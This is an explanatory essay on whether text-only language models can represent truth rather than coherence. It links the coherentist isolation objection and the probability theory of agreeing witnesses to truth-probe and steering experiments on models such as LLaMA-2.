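# Can a model trained only on text represent truth rather than mere coherence?

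## The isolation objection and how it applies to language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that these numbers differ in a regular way between true and false statements, so a simple formula can often distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain". Some of these researchers take this as evidence that the models represent truth.

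The claim that a language model represents truth is puzzling because the model may have had no input except text. It could learn which statements fit together, or which ones people tend to write down, and either might lead it to separate true statements from false ones cleanly without any connection to the way things are. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over a closely related problem, usually called the isolation objection. It concerns a person whose beliefs support one another perfectly but have no connection with reality.

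### Correspondence and coherence

Bertrand Russell plainly stated the ordinary view of truth in a 1912 chapter called *Truth and Falsehood*. The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because of an event in the seventeenth century, while the belief that he died in his bed is false, however vivid or carefully considered it is. This relation between a statement and the world is called correspondence, and it holds when things are as the statement describes them.

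The main rival is the coherence theory of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, the theory holds that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with a particular set of other propositions. On this view, other propositions, not features of the world, make a proposition true. The theory now has few supporters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives a simple example of the usual objection: "I am a coffee cup" coheres very well with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

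The coherence theory of justification is distinct from the coherence theory of truth, and it matters most for language models. On this theory, a person is justified in believing something when the belief belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern defenders typically do not hold the coherence theory of truth. They accept correspondence, or take the notion of truth for granted, and many add that coherence is a sign of truth. They must therefore explain why coherence, a relation among beliefs, should be a sign of truth, a relation between beliefs and the world.

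Consistency alone is too weak a definition of coherence, since "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent but unrelated. In the 1930s A. C. Ewing proposed that each belief in a coherent set must follow logically from the rest, which is too strict. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. These three claims cohere, but none of them follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis required only that each claim be more probable given the others. In 1985 Laurence BonJour combined logical and probabilistic consistency, many strong inferential links, few disconnected subsystems, and few unexplained anomalies. A person could check whether a set of beliefs meets any of these definitions by examining only the beliefs themselves, without comparing them with the world.

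### The two objections

That feature is the starting point of the isolation objection, which one can set out in four steps.

1. Coherence is a relation among the beliefs in a system.
2. Whether those beliefs are true depends on the world outside the system.
3. If coherence is sufficient for justification, then experience, the usual channel from the world to belief, has no essential part in justification.
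4. So the bare fact that a system is coherent gives no reason to expect that it describes the world accurately.

A companion argument, the alternative systems objection, turns on the number of coherent systems.

1. For any coherent system of beliefs there are others, equally coherent, that contradict it.
2. If coherence is sufficient for justification, all of these systems have it.
3. Systems that contradict one another cannot all be true, and few of them describe the world faithfully.
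4. So coherence does not indicate truth.

The opening premise of this second argument goes back to Russell, whose original example was a bishop hanged for murder. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another. The first set is easy to invent and could include a body, a trial, a hostile judge and a family that afterwards burned its letters. In the encyclopedia, the example is an objection to the coherence theory of truth, because a coherentist cannot appeal to the facts to pick out the right set. Coherentists reply that they mean coherence with a set of propositions that people believe, and nobody believes the set that includes the hanging.

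Moritz Schlick, the leading figure of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, argued in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that anyone who takes coherence as a general criterion of truth must count a fairy story as true as a chemistry textbook, provided the story contains no contradiction. He thought able philosophers had missed this because they were thinking only of the statements that occur in science. Those statements come from observation, so agreement among them is informative.

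### BonJour's reply and its failure

Most coherentists have responded by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. BonJour worked out an especially careful version in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. He observed that some beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous", meaning that they arise without inference or choice. For example, a woman glances at her desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. BonJour held that her other beliefs justify this one, since letting the visual experience justify it would have meant giving up coherentism. She believes that she has a spontaneous visual belief about a red book, that the light is normal and she is not drugged, and that spontaneous visual beliefs in such conditions are usually true. Together, these beliefs imply that there is probably a red book on the desk.

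He also added an Observation Requirement, under which a system of beliefs can be a candidate for empirical justification only if it contains laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. He intended this to rule out fairy stories. New spontaneous beliefs would keep arriving and would soon conflict with most invented systems, so if a system stayed coherent for a long time, the best explanation would be that it roughly matched reality.

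Haack (1992) points out in *Coherentism Discomposed* that the requirement is ambiguous. It might demand only that the woman *believe* she has spontaneous beliefs and *believe* they are reliable. This reading is compatible with coherentism because it concerns only her beliefs, but she could satisfy it without receiving any input from the world. Or it might demand that she actually *have* spontaneous beliefs prompted by her senses. This guarantees input, but her justification then depends on how some of her beliefs came about, so the theory is no longer coherentist. Haack shows that BonJour shifts between the two readings. In one chapter he says the requirement secures "at least apparent input from the world", but he drops the words "at least apparent" later, when he needs the requirement to show that coherent systems are probably true.

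BonJour came to agree. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he wrote that the coherentist can build in something that looks like empirical input, but cannot rule out "a mere semblance that fails to really deliver the genuine article". The alternative systems objection then returns, because each rival system can include its own assurance that its spontaneous beliefs occur and are reliable. In 1985 he had answered that a system must be one that somebody really believes and applies. He now saw that this answer relied on a direct awareness of one's own beliefs, which a coherentist has no right to assume. He gave up thoroughgoing coherentism, though he still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist part. According to Zalabardo, he moved to the view that experience supplies a foundation. Haack did not think this was an improvement. In her own theory, "foundherentism",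 experience plays a role in justification, but no class of beliefs rests on experience alone.

The narrow lesson of the isolation objection for machines is that sentences about observation are no substitute for observation, however many of them a system contains.

### A system whose only input is sentences

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given "So long and thanks for", the book's example model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In training, a program feeds the model real text and compares each prediction with the actual next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In this example, the loss is about 0.82 if the next token is "all" and about 2.53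 if it is "that". The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the model would give the actual token a higher probability in the same context. For large models, it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

Truth does not appear anywhere in the calculation. A token from a hoax counts exactly as much as a token from an almanac.

Companies usually train a model further after this stage. They show it examples of instructions and good responses, adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and reward it for correct solutions to problems with a checkable answer. This last step brings in a standard of correctness from outside the text. The isolation objection applies most strongly to a text-only model, meaning one that has learned solely by predicting text, with no images, sensors, tools or checked answers.

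A model trained only on text has no experience, so it seems to face the problem that BonJour could not solve. Its training text contains observation reports, such as "the thermometer read 31 degrees", and assurances that such reports are trustworthy, such as "thermometers are generally reliable", but the training program treats both as more tokens to predict. Together they meet the weaker reading of the Observation Requirement, which Haack showed does not guarantee any input from the world.

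Training favours whatever helps a model predict what people wrote, whether it is true or false. For example, people nearly always correctly finish the sentence "The square root of 4 is", which Jurafsky and Martin use as a textbook example, so a model that gets square roots right will predict such text better than one that does not. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) claims that nothing in the training objective "demands or even permits it to track truth", but the word "permits" goes too far. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that a system *can* be internally coherent while systematically disconnected from the world. Whether this is true of a given model has to be investigated.

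A text-only model also differs from the isolated believer in that its corpus, the body of text it is trained on, is not a coherent system. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that text from the internet is generally incoherent, and that a model's task is to learn its training data. Any coherence in a model is therefore not simply copied from the corpus.

The origin of the text matters more. Schlick's remark about science applies to much of a corpus, since people looked at thermometers, maps and parish registers and then wrote sentences. The world shaped the text through its writers, and in that sense a text-only model indirectly has what Haack's stronger reading requires. But the model has no reliable mark on each sentence to show how that sentence came about, and Schlick thought that everything depended on this. He wrote that people accept a frequently reported fact of geography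 without checking it because they know how such reports tend to arise, not because of the size of the majority. A model that merely counted assertions could identify the majority claim but would lack this reason for accepting it, although agreement between independent reports can itself be evidence under conditions that probability theory makes precise.

BonJour also set himself a harder task than anyone needs to set a language model. He wanted the believer to have good grounds, available from the inside, for trusting her own beliefs. Researchers who look for truth in a network can settle for less: some pattern in its numbers that varies with the facts, whether or not anything in the network could vouch for it. A thermometer meets that standard, and nobody expects it to justify its readings. (Whether the pattern would also be *about* the facts is a further question, which belongs to the theory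 of reference.)

By this more modest standard, coherence may even help. Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, distinguishes coherence as the structure of justification from coherence as a way to sort the output of fallible sources such as perception and memory. He attributes the second idea to early coherentists like F. H. Bradley and argues that it escapes some of the standard objections. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, describes the corresponding hope that a language model might in principle use the inferential links between truths to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text. This can work only if the text is already accurate enough. Russell likewise granted that coherence is often an important test of truth "after a certain amount of truth has become known".

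### Activations, probes and AUROC

To find out what a model has learned, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text. In a large model, each list is thousands of numbers long, so one can think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from these points. To build one for truth, a researcher labels a set of statements true or false, runs them through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer, often at each statement's last token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The researcher chooses weights that give true statements high scores and false statements low ones. One simple method is to take the average activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones.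 The result is a "truth direction" in activation space, and a statement's score is how far its activations lie along it. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

The researcher then uses the probe to score statements that weren't used to fit it. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

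In *Social Priors* (2026), for instance, the probe is one direction, fitted once at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, and then frozen. On 200 new statements it reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models, with a median of 0.96. But AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks true statements above false ones. In the median case, a cut-off that let through 1% of the false statements let through only half of the true ones.

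### Four things the score might follow

A high AUROC shows that something in the activations separates the statements labelled true from those labelled false, but not what that something is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe may pick up the researchers' labelling choices rather than what the model represents. Even when every label is correct, at least four explanations for the separation remain.

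The score might track what is true of the world, as the name "truth direction" suggests, or it might track corpus consensus, meaning what most of the training text that bears on a question asserts or implies. Consensus depends on content, so it differs from how often a particular string of words appears. Hardly any page contains the sentence "Jane Austen was not a plumber", but the corpus implies it. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) describes language models as drawing on "received and mostly conventional wisdom", and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of truth probes, concedes that they probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that systems without sense organs need a theory on which a community of speakers determines what is true. Such a theory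 removes the distinction between consensus and truth by definition, and anyone who thinks a whole community can be wrong about how somebody died will want to keep that distinction.

A high score might also mean only that a statement fits with the rest of what the model has absorbed. This possibility is hard to rule out, because a real representation of truth should be coherent too. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes coherence one of its requirements for counting something as a model's belief, and notes that researchers can test for it without knowing which statements are true. For the same reason, such a test cannot distinguish a coherent true system from a coherent false one.

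Finally, the score might track whether a particular source endorses the statement, such as an encyclopedia, the user, or a character the model is playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides a little evidence against this. Its probe for separating what people of a past era believed from what was false for that era is nearly orthogonal to its truth probe, so a statement's score on one can change a lot with hardly any change in its score on the other. The truth probe may still be tracking coherence or likelihood, as the paper acknowledges.

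Ordinary test statements do little to distinguish these candidates. "Paris is in France" is true, most pages that bear on the matter agree with it, it fits with everything else about Paris, and encyclopedias endorse it. We need cases where the candidates give different verdicts. Consider the sentence "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" in four corpora. The first is the ordinary corpus. In the second, somebody has copied a bare rumour of the hanging onto most pages that mention her death, but left her letters and the parish records unchanged. In the third, the forged corpus, the letters, court rolls and registers all fit a hanging, while most pages still contain one unsupported sentence stating that she died in bed. In the fourth, a prankster has edited one encyclopedia to include the hanging. The table gives the verdict on the sentence that a signal of each kind would produce.

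| What the signal follows | Ordinary corpus | Copied rumour | Forged records | Edited encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | false | false | false | false |
| Corpus consensus | false | true | false | false |
| Coherence | false | false | true | false |
| Endorsement by the encyclopedia | false | false | false | true |

In the ordinary corpus, all four signals agree, so a low probe score for the sentence doesn't show which signal the probe detects. Each altered corpus reveals one of the signals that could be mistaken for truth.

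The top row is the hardest for a text-only model to produce. To answer "false" all the way across it, the model would have to discount the rumour because the letters contradict it, but discount the forged letters because so many pages disagree with them. A fixed preference for consensus or for coherence would not do both. The model would need something like Schlick's attention to origins, worked out from the text itself. If the forger had altered every page of the corpus, the model could get her death right only by luck, however much it trained on those pages, and the same is true of a historian who had nothing else to read.

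## Agreeing witnesses: when agreement between texts is evidence about the world

Accounts by people who never met give a historian much better evidence than a set of forgeries does. In a 1946 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls famous, C. I. Lewis explained why by considering "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may do little to confirm the story, which may be unlikely to begin with. But a lying or mistaken witness could tell many different false stories, so several independent witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing repeatedly from a huge lot of marbles and getting the only white one each time.

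Lewis set two conditions for agreement to count as evidence. First, the witnesses must not have colluded. Otherwise, unreliable reporters would serve the truth whenever they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement", as a remark quoted in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) puts it. Second, each report must carry some weight by itself. He thought this weight could be slight, but if it were zero, no amount of agreement would help.

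BonJour rejected this last condition in 1985. He thought Lewis's own example showed that independent witnesses need no initial credibility. This matters to coherentists because, if agreement can create credibility from nothing, a system of beliefs does not have to get any from experience.

### The arithmetic of agreement

We can settle the dispute with probability theory once we define the dispute's terms exactly. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. P(A | E₁) is the probability of A given the first report.

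- **Conditional independence:** for someone who already knows whether A is true, one report carries no information about the other. In symbols, P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds with "not A" in place of A.
- **No individual credibility:** a single report leaves the probability of A unchanged, so P(A | E₁) = P(A).

Reports that are independent conditional on the facts can still be correlated. In Olsson's example, Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. This makes it more likely that Robert is one, and therefore that he has a gun and that Helen will say he has one. Conditional independence excludes only influence that does not depend on the facts, such as a telephone call between Peter and Helen.

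Suppose that A has a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each witness is 1.5 times as likely to report A if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes's theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent reports multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, which gives odds of 57.7 to 9 and a probability of about 0.87. If nine of the witnesses just repeat the first, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 0.14. If each witness is as likely to report A when it is false as when it is true, the reports don't change the odds.

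| Ten agreeing reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent reports | 57.7 | 0.87 |
| Three independent reports and seven copies | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| One report and nine copies | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Ten independent reports with no individual credibility | 1 | 0.10 |

The result in the bottom row counts against BonJour. Agreement can increase credibility that witnesses already have, but under these conditions it cannot make them credible if they have no credibility individually. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended the result to witnesses who say different things that fit together.

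Lewis also held that nobody needs to know how credible the witnesses are, because less credible witnesses only have to agree more extensively. The arithmetic partly supports him. If each report were 1.1 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, instead of 1.5 times, it would take 43 independent reports to raise the claim's probability to 0.87. But someone with a fixed number of reports and no estimate of their credibility cannot tell how probable the claim has become. Olsson later pressed this point in *Against Coherence*, as Huemer (2006) explains in a review of the book.

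### Why the result seems wrong

Many people find the bottom row hard to believe. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche gives a case with ten equally likely suspects and twenty witnesses who all independently name Smith. If none of the witnesses has any individual credibility, the probability that Smith did it is still 0.1. This seems wrong because it is hard to imagine twenty people all picking Smith by accident.

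The answer depends on how often a witness with no credibility lies. There are nine wrong names to choose from, so such a witness is nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. If Smith is guilty, the witness names him with probability 0.1. If he is innocent, the witness lies with probability 0.9 and picks Smith from the nine false names with probability 1/9, which again gives 0.1. Twenty such witnesses are extremely unlikely to all name Smith, but this is equally unlikely whether he is guilty or innocent, so their agreement is not evidence of his guilt.

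People who find this absurd are probably imagining a witness who is as likely to be honest as not. That witness names Smith half the time if he is guilty and one time in eighteen if he is innocent. A single report raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. Roche suggests that BonJour had this kind of witness in mind, and meant by "no credibility" that a single report leaves its claim with a probability of 0.5. If so, BonJour and Lewis may not have disagreed about the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would be a non-standard notion of lacking credibility.

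Roche's main defence of coherentism is that coherentists deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. They can accept that a belief may be correlated with the facts without such support. He adapts BonJour's story of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he is one. Norman's belief that the President is in New York makes it more likely that the President is there, and a coherentist can grant this while calling the belief unjustified. On this view, the theorem does not refute the coherence theory of justification. It still bears on language models, because a text-only model needs its training text to be correlated with the facts, whether or not anybody would call the result justified.

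These calculations all assume that false reports tend to differ from one another. Roche notes that if every witness had a strong motive to accuse Smith and no motive to accuse anyone else, their agreement would be unsurprising even if they had never met.

### Does more coherence mean more probability?

Given some further assumptions, two impossibility theorems rule out the claim that, among independent and somewhat credible reports, the more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. A coherentist who accepts both of Lewis's conditions might otherwise have fallen back on this weaker claim.

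Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims, with one witness for each claim. They assume that the coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations. In the table below, the middle columns give the prior probability that none, exactly one, exactly two or all three of the claims are false. The last two columns give the probability that all three are true after the witnesses have reported them. In one of these columns, each report is ten times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false, and in the other, twice as likely.

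| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Reports 10 times likelier if true | Reports twice as likely if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Reports from good witnesses nearly rule out two or three of the claims being false, so which set is more probable depends mainly on the chance that exactly one is false. That chance is lower for T, so T is more probable. Reports from poor witnesses don't rule out two or three false claims, and T is less probable because it has a large chance of containing two. The set that a measure ranks as more coherent is therefore the less probable one at one of these two levels of reliability. The prior probability that all the claims are true is the same for both sets, so it cannot explain the difference.

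Olsson's theorem, from *Against Coherence* (2005), needs only two witnesses who both report A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes any coherence measure that scores their reports differently under different probability assignments. He then chooses the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the assignment with higher coherence makes A less probable. So no measure that varies in this simple case always rises with the likelihood of truth.

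Both theorems concern what *always* holds, so coherence might still be a useful clue. Hartmann and Trpin (2023) tested this with simulations in *Why Coherence Matters*. They generated random sets of two to seven claims and checked how well various measures of coherence separated the wholly true sets from the rest. All the measures did better than chance. But fairy tales are coherent too, so they required each claim, true or false, to be supported by some true piece of evidence. The result is consistent with Lewis, since coherence was informative among claims that already had some link to the truth.

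### Giving up independence

Huemer no longer thinks that his 1997 proof refutes coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that a coherentist can replace conditional independence with a weaker condition: given that the first witness asserts A, the second is more likely to assert A if it is true than if it is false. This condition still excludes a second witness who simply copies the first.

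Agreement between witnesses can be evidence even when neither has any individual credibility. For example, two witnesses might each name Smith half the time, whether or not he is guilty. If he is guilty, they always give the same answer, and if he is innocent, their answers are independent. The probability that both name him is then 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.25 if he is innocent. If both name him, the odds of his guilt therefore double, which raises a prior probability of 0.1 to about 0.18.

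In the example, the probability that neither witness names Smith is also 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.25 if he is innocent, so their joint silence is as good evidence of his guilt as their both naming him. Huemer proves that this problem is general. To avoid it, he redefines a lack of credibility to mean that A keeps its prior probability when one witness asserts it and the other does not. The three conditions are then consistent and no longer have the unwanted consequence. However, this change concedes most of what Lewis wanted. If the probability of A stays the same when only one witness asserts A and rises when both do, then the first witness's report must already raise it somewhat before the second has spoken, because the second may yet agree.

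Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. One witness telling a story twice produces the same contents as two witnesses each telling it once, but only the second case looks like evidence. Wheeler and Scheines build a theory around this difference in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*. Suppose two witnesses say that Mrs White murdered Dr Black, and the police then learn that one of them was nowhere near the scene and repeated what the other told her to say. That witness's statement is now worthless as evidence, even though the two statements agree as well as before, because the value of their agreement depends on what caused it.

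They represent causes as arrows in a diagram and work out which evidence is still informative once other evidence is known. Suppose the police know that Black had just inherited a fortune, which makes the murder more likely. A newspaper report that he was rich coheres very well with this but adds nothing to the case against White, because it is connected with her guilt only through the fortune. Miss Scarlett's statement that White did it adds to the case even if it coheres only weakly with the inheritance.

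This reply is the most useful one for thinking about text. It doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but explains why no score computed from the contents of a set of sentences could indicate truth in the way coherentists wanted.

### A corpus as a body of testimony

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so applying their results to a training corpus is an extrapolation. It treats each passage that asserts or implies a claim as a witness's report.

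Most writers have had contact with the world, so they are more likely to write that Lisbon is on the coast if it is than if it isn't. Each report therefore has some credibility on its own, and a large corpus contains many authors who never read one another. Agreement among enough of them is good evidence, and a model that learned what they agree on would have learned something that varies with the facts, which answers the crude form of the isolation objection.

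Texts can support the same claim without repeating it. James Van Cleve, quoted by Roche, gives an example of this looser kind of coherence. Someone remembers a commotion in the night, a smell of skunk and a lid on the garbage can at bedtime, and in the morning finds the can knocked over. In a corpus, letters, timetables and price lists can support a claim their writers never had in mind. Such evidence may be especially valuable, since people who are not discussing a claim have little reason to copy one another's opinion of it.

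But people copy a great deal. If a thousand pages state that Jane Austen was hanged, and all of them copied the claim from one page, together they provide no more evidence than that one page. The model is still trained on all thousand, so training rewards it for matching how often people repeat a claim, whether or not the repetition is evidence for it. Deleting word-for-word duplicates would leave the paraphrased copies in place.

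Shared errors weaken the evidence in a similar way, even when no page copies another. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1 and, if false, a 10% chance of being a popular mistake that every writer makes. Universal agreement then has a probability of at least 0.1 even if the claim is false, so it can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 10. No number of agreeing pages can raise the claim's probability above 10/19, or about 0.53, whereas a reader who treated the pages as independent reports would be practically certain of it.

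A model might be able to work out, to some extent, which sources deserve trust from the text alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that on some measures of coherence, and in at least a standard kind of case, greater coherence makes it more likely that the *sources* are reliable. A model might learn in this way to discount a site that often contradicts the others. But sites that copy one another would look extremely reliable by the same test, unless something else in the text revealed the copying, such as the same odd misspelling on every page.

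The isolation objection can therefore hold for some claims and not others. A text-only model could have a strong link to the world for the position of Lisbon and none for a much-copied anecdote, even if the same number of pages asserted both.

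## True and false sentences about cities: the discovery of truth directions

The best-known experiments on truth directions are about where cities are located, a subject on which a text-only model should have a strong link to the world.

### The first classifier

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect a text predictor to represent whether a sentence is false. A text that states that the sun orbits the Earth will probably go on to call this an old misconception, whereas a text that states that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that distinguishes the false sentence from the true one can therefore predict the next words better. But writers correct the statements that they *take* to be false, so representing which statements most people reject would improve the model's predictions just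 as much instead.

To look for such a signal, they compiled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they started from a published table. A true sentence, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", pairs an entry with its own property, and a false one uses a property from another row. They ran the sentences through OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, two models from Meta, and trained a small neural network to classify the activations as true or false. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

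At each model's best layer, the classifier labelled 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, where guessing would give 50%. For LLaMA-2-7B it did best on cities, at 92%, and worst on chemical elements, at 69%. Azaria and Mitchell suspected this was because the training text contained more about cities. When they showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it to judge a sentence itself, it did barely better than chance, so its activations held information that its answers did not reveal.

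A classifier might do this well just by detecting the probability the model assigns to each sentence, but Azaria and Mitchell gave examples that count against this. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the sentence is shorter and partly because people often write it. The classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62, on a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true. It also made mistakes, giving 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which is true but contains a very rare word. The examples cover only 14 sentences, too few to prove the point.

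The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that the classifier failed on sentences containing "not". It had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

### Finding the place where the model sums up a sentence

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler sentences in *The Geometry of Truth*. Each main dataset follows one template. There are 1,496 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", 354 of the form "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'", and two sets of 1,980 that compare numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In other datasets, they negated the city and Spanish sentences with "not" or joined two city sentences with "and" or "or".

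The cities came from Geonames, a public database of place names. Each city had one true sentence and one false sentence, which named a wrong country drawn at random in proportion to how often that country appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been true more often than others, and a probe could have learned that pattern instead of truth.

The next problem was where to look, since a model computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. The researchers gave LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, two city sentences marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a verdict. Then they replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the sentence true, and saved the new activations. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activations at one token and one layer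 with those from the Toronto prompt. If this moved the model's answer towards TRUE, the activations there must influence the verdict.

The replacement had a large effect at the city's name, as one would expect, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. It also had a large effect at the statement's last word, "Canada", and at its full stop. Both are identical in the two prompts, so any difference there must come from the model's processing of the sentence as a whole. Marks and Tegmark took most of their later measurements at the full stop, using layer 15 in this model.

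Whether the test sentences end with a full stop matters a good deal. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in their final content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without the full stop, true and false sentences already separated slightly before the model's first layer, with an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models. That small advantage could only come from the identity of the last word. With the full stop, the AUROC there was exactly 0.5, which is chance.

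### The difference-of-means probe

With the activations in hand, Marks and Tegmark fitted the simple kind of probe that subtracts one average from another, which they called a mass-mean probe. With μ₊ for the average of the true sentences and μ₋ for that of the false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

and the probe's score for a sentence with activations x is

p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

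The dot denotes a linear probe's weighted sum, and σ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1. The dataset's average activations are subtracted from x before scoring.

Suppose activations had only two entries. If the true sentences averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2), θ would be (2, −1) and the overall average would be (2, 1.5). Subtracting that average from a new sentence at (4, 1) gives (2, −0.5). Its total is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, which gives a score of about 0.99. A sentence at (1, 1) gets a total of −1.5 and a score of about 0.18.

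The more usual method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can give a misleading direction. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as city size, along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel the interference from city size. The tilted direction may classify well, but it is not the direction along which the model represents truth. The difference of means is not tilted in this way, provided city size varies independently of truth.

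To check that the probes had not just learned about cities or numbers, Marks and Tegmark tested them on other datasets. Probes fitted only to number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified more than 95% of the Spanish sentences correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B with every fitting method they tried. Knowing the order of numbers between fifty and a hundred doesn't help anyone translate "nariz", so the model must represent something that the two sorts of sentence share.

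The results depended on model size. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by superficial features such as the presence of the word "eighty". LLaMA-2-13B separated true from false sentences, but along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Only LLaMA-2-70B separated them along the same direction for both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties of a sentence, possibly including its truth.

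### Changing the model's answer

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations while the model read a false sentence and subtracted it while the model read a true one. Other researchers call this steering. Each prompt contained labelled Spanish examples and ended with a new Spanish sentence for the model to judge. The direction came from other datasets, such as the one about cities.

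They measured the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE. Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false sentences and 0.8 for true ones, a gap of 1.4. If adding the direction raises the average for false sentences to 0.59, it closes 1.19 of the 1.4 gap, an effect of 0.85. An effect of 0 means the average for false sentences did not change, and an effect of 1 means it rose to the normal average for true ones. The table gives the results for several directions.

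| Sentences used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Both kinds of number comparison | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
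| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

So a direction found in sentences about where cities are can almost completely reverse a model's true/false labels for sentences about Spanish vocabulary. Two later papers report similar results. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated the intervention using sentences about cities and their negations and got effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 originally. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along difference-of-means directions switched the True or False label in almost all cases, though less reliably on Qwen.

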